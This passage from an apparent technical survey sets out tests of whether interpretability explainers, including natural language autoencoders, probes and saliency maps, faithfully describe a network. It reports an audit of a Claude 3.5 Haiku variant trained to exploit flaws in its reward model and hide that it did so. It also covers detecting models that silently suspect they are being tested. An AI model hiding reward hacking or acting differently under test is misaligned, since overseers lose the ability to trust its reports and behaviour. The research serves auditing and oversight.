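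Denamganaï also found little sign that the explanations use a private code. A typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way to another conversation's explanation, although 5% of paraphrases moved it more than 25%. The outside model belongs to the same family as the verbalizer, so the two may share some conventions.

All the false claims in this test concern the conversation, so anyone can check them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld extend the argument to claims about what the network is doing. In their example, an explanation mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the second part could be deleted, or replaced with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's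 social class, without much effect on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested deletion only on claims about the input, so their results don't address this problem.

Šekrst and Geld's argument shows that researchers need other evidence, preferably from interventions, to support claims about the network's processing, though it doesn't show that such claims are usually false.

### More layers and harder tests

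*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) based its tests on the kinds of questions an auditor might ask. The target model was Qwen3-8B, and the standard verbalizer read one activation from layer 24.

In the first test, a model had to identify the age group of the authors of 901 blog posts, the period of 996 book excerpts, and the native language of the writers of 849 essays. Qwen3-8B answered better from the verbalizer's explanations than from the original text under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. This goes beyond the earlier verbalizer results, in which the text alone was usually enough. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text than Qwen3-8B did from the explanations, so the information was in the text and Qwen3-8B was failing to report it. The verbalizer was also trained on summaries written by another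 Claude model, which may have taught it to mention such traits. An input-only baseline trained on the same summaries would show how much the activations contributed.

The second test is closer to faithfulness. Qwen3-8B answered a series of multiple-choice questions. A mark indicated the correct option in every question except the last, where it indicated a wrong one. Bazzani and Mossing reran the last question without the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. They then asked a judge model to determine this from the explanation, using 438 cases where the mark had caused the error and 438 where it had not. Scores improved during the first 100 training steps, but neither further training nor any change to the method raised them.

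Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), in which several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than the transcript alone.

They also tried several changes to the method:

- **Multilayer input.** The verbalizer receives activations from all 28 layers between 8 and 35, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This improved the detection of concepts inserted at layer 12. It also helped on six secret-word models from the Taboo game whose words were easier to read from early layers. Other scores stayed about the same or improved.
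- **Earlier positions.** A learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens improved answers about a book's period but made little difference elsewhere.
- **Factual supervision.** For the last 50 training steps, a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, but the verbalizer became worse at detecting inserted concepts. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

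Factual supervision makes the explanations more reliable as descriptions of the text, but the judge can't check claims about the network's internal state and ignores them. Similarly, the multilayer reward rewards the verbalizer for reporting what another layer contains only if this helps to rebuild layer 24.

Another variant, which read 12 consecutive activations, produced explanations that repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The full variant reached an FVE of about 0.8, but a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached 0.64. Most of the variant's score was therefore achievable without any description of the network.

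Longer training can also make explanations less useful. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to reveal a book's period, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Evidence from steering and audits

Some evidence for the method does not depend on the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", and replaced its references to rabbits with references to mice. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

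In a second experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model more likely to give an odd number, so steering did more than promote a word from the edited text. But the effect was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the setup through the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influences the output, but they point out that it could represent an instruction rather than a belief about rewards. A simpler limitation is that the steering direction comes from two texts, so a sentence the researchers made up might work just as well as one from the verbalizer. The experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into effective interventions, but they are weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly.

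The method's most prominent use is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. But Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would produce the same pattern. The measure is therefore useful for comparing sets of prompts but doesn't establish what the model believes.

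In an auditing exercise, researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of this behavior without access to the training data. Auditors with sparse autoencoders did not reliably do so. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on documents describing the flaws, so its explanations may have drawn on what it learned from those documents rather than on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since either source reveals something the model has learned. Researchers could test whether the activation contributed by giving the same verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku.

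Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a target swap in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtract the original model's activations from those of a Taboo model and verbalize the difference. This recovers the secret word for most of the Taboo models, and further training on such differences improves recovery on models left out of that training. The subtraction removes much of what the two models share, so a correct answer is good evidence that the explanation reflects something specific to the Taboo model, though it doesn't show how that model uses the word to choose its hints.

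## Choosing and combining tests of faithfulness

Blasi Núñez and colleagues learned something specific about a Taboo model by comparing it with the original model. Measuring how much information an explanation contains can't replace such a comparison.

### What information theory leaves out

A trained network with fixed weights is a function, so the same photograph always produces the same activations. Let *X* be the input, *A* the activations and *Y* the correct label. In terms of mutual information,

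*I*(*A*; *Y* | *X*) = 0

Anyone with the photograph, the network and unlimited computing power could recompute *A*, so *A* can't add any information about the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that BERT's representations contain no more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence itself does. Masks, concept scores and written explanations can't add information either, because explainers compute them from the input or the activations.

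Replacing the correct label with the network's own output doesn't help, because the input determines that output too. The activations can add information beyond the input only if the network varies. Suppose we run one of two bird classifiers, chosen with equal probability, and they disagree on 150 of 1,000 photographs. On each of those 150, the photograph leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the output, which the activations can remove by revealing which classifier is running. On the other 850, the photograph already determines the output, so the activations can add at most 0.15 bits per photograph on average. Interventions also create variation, because an overwritten state is no longer determined by the input.

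Comparisons on a single, undisturbed network are still useful because real explainers have limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. Their measure, *usable information*, depends on a set *V* of predictors that the reader may use:

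*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = lowest average of −log *f*(*y* | *x*) that any predictor *f* in *V* achieves

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* when the predictor receives no input. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller *V*, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what activations add to a baseline *B*:

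*I*ᵥ(*A* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *A*)

They train one predictor on *B* alone and another on *B* and *A* together. Training separate predictors on *A* and *B* can give a different answer. Suppose the label consists of two independent bits, and *B* reveals only one while *A* reveals only the other. Separate predictors each gain 1 bit, so the activations appear to add nothing, but the predictor trained on both gains 2 bits, which shows that the activations add 1 bit.

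If *B* is the raw input, a positive result means that the network's processing made the label easier to predict, but the network's decision may not depend on the same information. The result also depends on *V*, and it falls to zero once the predictors are powerful enough to recompute the activations.

### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reveals what a representation contains or has simply learned the task. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising words. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

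| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones.

Pimentel and colleagues object that learning the task and extracting the information are the same thing, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available. Hewitt and colleagues reply that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. For faithfulness, the reply is more convincing, because a powerful probe can compute properties that the network never computes.

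Selectivity can still be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that representations contain no information useful for a random task. Low selectivity therefore leaves the source of a probe's accuracy uncertain, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also concludes.

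A control also has to target a shortcut that is actually available. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

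### Sanity checks for saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested maps of the pixels that matter for a prediction in two ways. The first check replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. The second trained the same architecture on shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the original network learned.

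When the network's weights were randomized, simple gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. The Guided Backpropagation maps also looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Visual inspection was unreliable for other methods too. With Integrated Gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after much of the network was randomized, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original map.

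Later work qualified the verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of weight randomisation depend on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the check as a complementary diagnostic for similar reasons, citing known shortcomings of randomising weights from the output down. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still recommends reporting at least one of the two checks.

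*Unifying VXAI* notes that weight randomisation works for any type of explanation if researchers can measure how similar two explanations are. It also describes the opposite check, in which researchers change the network without changing its behaviour, and the explanation should stay the same.

Researchers can randomise the explainer as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of sparse autoencoders at or near random values and trained the rest. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four standard designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics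 Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found similar scores whether the target network was trained or random.

### Input-only baselines and copied errors

The following five tests apply these lessons to explainers, starting with the easiest to run. In the formulas below, *N*(*x*) is the target network's output, *E*(*x*) is the explainer's output and *y* is the correct label. We again use the 1,000 bird photographs, on which the network made 200 errors and the explainer agreed with it 79% of the time. Suppose this explainer takes the network's activations as input and has its own output layer.

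For the *input-only baseline*, researchers train a model *B* of similar capacity on the same inputs and training targets as the explainer, but without the activations. Then they compare scores:

gain = score(*E*) − score(*B*)

If the explainer clearly outscores a model of the same capacity that sees only the input, the input alone was not enough for such a model to match its score. Without a clear gain, the explainer's score is not evidence that it used the network's internal states.

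*Agreement on errors* is a better score for this comparison than overall agreement. It uses only the photographs the network got wrong:

error agreement = share of inputs with *N*(*x*) ≠ *y* on which *E*(*x*) = *N*(*x*)

A high value rules out the possibility that the explainer and the network agree only because both are accurate.

The explainer copied 40 of the 200 errors, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%. A baseline with the same task accuracy copied 36. Both models labelled the same photographs, so a paired test is appropriate. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues also used, uses only the photographs where exactly one model copied the error.

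Suppose both models copied 28 of the errors, the explainer alone copied 12 and the baseline alone copied 8. If neither model had an advantage, each of the 20 photographs where only one model copied the error would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time (*p* = 0.50). The estimated advantage is 2 percentage points, with an interval of about −2 to 6. The amount of overlap hardly matters, because even if the explainer had copied all 36 of the errors that the baseline copied and four more, *p* would be 0.125.

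A weak baseline can make an explainer look better than it is. If the baseline had been so poorly trained that it copied only 20 errors, the explainer would seem to have learned a lot from the activations. The baseline also needs similar task accuracy, which limits how many errors it can copy.

A baseline can also be too strong. Li and colleagues used the target model itself as their text-only baseline, so the baseline could recompute the target's activations. Its tie with LIT therefore doesn't show that LIT ignored the target's knowledge.

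### Swapping the target network

For a *target swap*, researchers replace *N* with another network, *N*′, that gives different answers on a known set of inputs *D*. They then run the explainer on the new network and record its output, *E*′(*x*):

following rate = share of *D* on which *E*′(*x*) = *N*′(*x*)

A high rate rules out an explainer that would give the same output for any competent network. The explanation should also change. If the new network relies on thistles instead of yellow bellies, the belly score should matter less.

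Suppose researchers retrain a copy of the bird classifier until it gives a different, wrong species on 150 photographs. The explainer matches the copy's new answers on 12 of them, or 8%, with an uncertainty interval of about 5% to 13%. If it matched the copy as often as it matched the original, it would do so on about 118. Some of the 12 matches may be coincidences, so researchers should check how many of those answers the explainer already gave before the copy replaced the original.

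The rate is also well below 20%, the share of original errors that the explainer copied. This suggests that many of those 40 errors were confusions that most bird classifiers would make, such as between two similar warblers. The LIT verbalizer failed in a similar way on PersonaQA's shuffled facts.

A swap reveals little if the two networks are too similar. If they had disagreed on only three photographs and the explainer had followed the change on none of them, its true following rate could still be as high as 71%. Two networks can also give the same outputs for different reasons, and researchers then have to compare the explanations.

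Very different networks cause other problems. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on activations from Llama, and it correctly answered at most 20% of questions of any type, compared with 41% to 84% when both models were Llama. The verbalizer may have failed to learn Llama's internal format. A fine-tuned copy of the original network avoids this problem. Random networks are also a useful control, as the alignment-map results showed, but an explainer that can tell a trained network from a random one may still fail to tell two trained networks apart.

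### Cutting or resampling the side channel

This test leaves the readable latent variables alone and changes whatever else reaches the explainer's output. Let *r*(*x*) be the information in the side channel. Researchers *cut* the channel by setting *r* to a fixed value, such as zero, or *resample* it by taking *r* from another input, *x*′:

loss = agreement of *E* − agreement of *E* with *r*(*x*) replaced by *r*(*x*′)

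A small loss rules out heavy reliance on the side channel. Researchers can also measure how much the readable variables matter by resampling them while keeping *r* fixed.

Suppose the bird explainer passes 50 unnamed numbers to its output layer alongside the concept scores, and removing them lowers agreement from 79% to 55%. Both figures come from the same photographs, so the uncertainty in the difference again depends on how many photographs gain or lose a match. If 260 lose a match and 20 gain one, the net loss is 24 points (interval about 21 to 27), which is about three in ten of the original matches.

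The remaining 55% isn't necessarily faithful, and cutting the side channel doesn't remove a code hidden in the concept scores. Detecting such a code requires a test like EVAL-X or the independent reconstructor.

Cutting can exaggerate the loss by creating states that never occur normally. The output layer may never have received goldfinch concept scores with all 50 unnamed numbers at zero, so some of the 24 points lost may come from that unfamiliar combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push a network outside its normal range of states. In its synthetic examples, such states can falsely confirm a hypothesis by activating hidden pathways, much as in the subspace illusion.

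*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score other models' answers, checks for unusual states with the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = √((*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ))

where *a* is the altered state, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal states. The library flags states with *D* above 2. Applied directly to long vectors, this threshold would flag almost everything, because a normally distributed vector of 768 numbers typically has a distance of about √768, or 28. A high percentile of the distances among real states would be a better threshold. Researchers can also resample from photographs with similar concept scores, which makes impossible combinations less likely.

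### Intervening on the original network

The last test checks a prediction from the explanation in the target network itself:

1. Use the explanation to predict the effect of a change, before making it. For example, replacing the state for a yellow belly with one from a white-bellied bird should lower the probability of "goldfinch" by 0.3.
2. Make the change in the original network, keeping its weights and later layers intact.
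3. Compare the predicted and actual effects.
4. Repeat the test with random changes of the same size.

The prediction error is

error = average of |predicted effect − (*N*(*x* with *a* replaced by *a*′) − *N*(*x*))|

where *a* is the original state and *a*′ is its replacement. If the error is small and random changes don't have the predicted effects, the test rules out the possibility that the variable matters only inside the explainer.

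Paulo and Belrose (2025) draw a similar distinction for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Using a description to predict when a feature is active tests only a correlation, while using it to predict the effect of changing the feature tests a causal claim.

Even a correct prediction can be misleading if the output changes through another route. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, demonstrate this with *insertion*, a test that adds pixels in order of their claimed importance and records how confident the network becomes in its original answer. They optimised pixel rankings for this score directly and got the highest scores in their comparison. Then they identified the internal channels that supported the network's answer on the intact image, disabled them and repeated the test:

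ρ = insertion score with these channels disabled / original insertion score

For the optimised rankings, ρ was about 0.79 on one network and 0.82 on another, compared with 0.36 to 0.46 for most other methods. The optimised rankings therefore produced the right answer largely through other channels. Disabling the same number of random channels hardly affected any method. Zhang and McMillan disable channels by setting them to zero, which they acknowledge can also create unnatural states.

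Researchers should therefore check the intermediate states as well as the output. An intervention that has no effect can also be misleading, as in the network with two sufficient pathways.

### The verdict on the bird explainer

The first four tests give no good reason to trust this explainer as a description of the network. The target swap is the strongest evidence against it, since even the top of the interval, 13%, is far below 79%. The baseline comparison is less decisive because it can't rule out a small contribution from the activations.

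This conclusion applies only to the explainer. The network may still use belly colour, and researchers would have to intervene on the network to find out. The table shows how to adapt each test to the three ways of wiring an explainer.

| Test | Latents from activations, network's own output layers | Latents from activations, new output layer | Separate model that reads the input |
|---|---|---|---|
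| Input-only baseline | Predict the latents from the input and pass them to the same output layers | Replace the activations with features learned from the input | Train the same model on correct labels, since it already works without activations |
| Agreement on errors | Compare with random latents, because the network's own layers may reproduce its errors | Compare with a baseline that learned from the same training targets | Use inputs from outside the training data |
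| Target swap | Compare explanations, because the outputs may follow automatically | Use a fine-tuned copy and keep the explainer fixed | Retrain on the new network's outputs, then compare explanations |
| Side channel | Remove residuals and error terms | Resample unnamed units and residuals, and round the concept scores | Resample any other states that reach the output |
| Intervention on the network | Test changes that did not help to train the explainer | Change the activations and run the original output layer | Find a matching state in the target network first |
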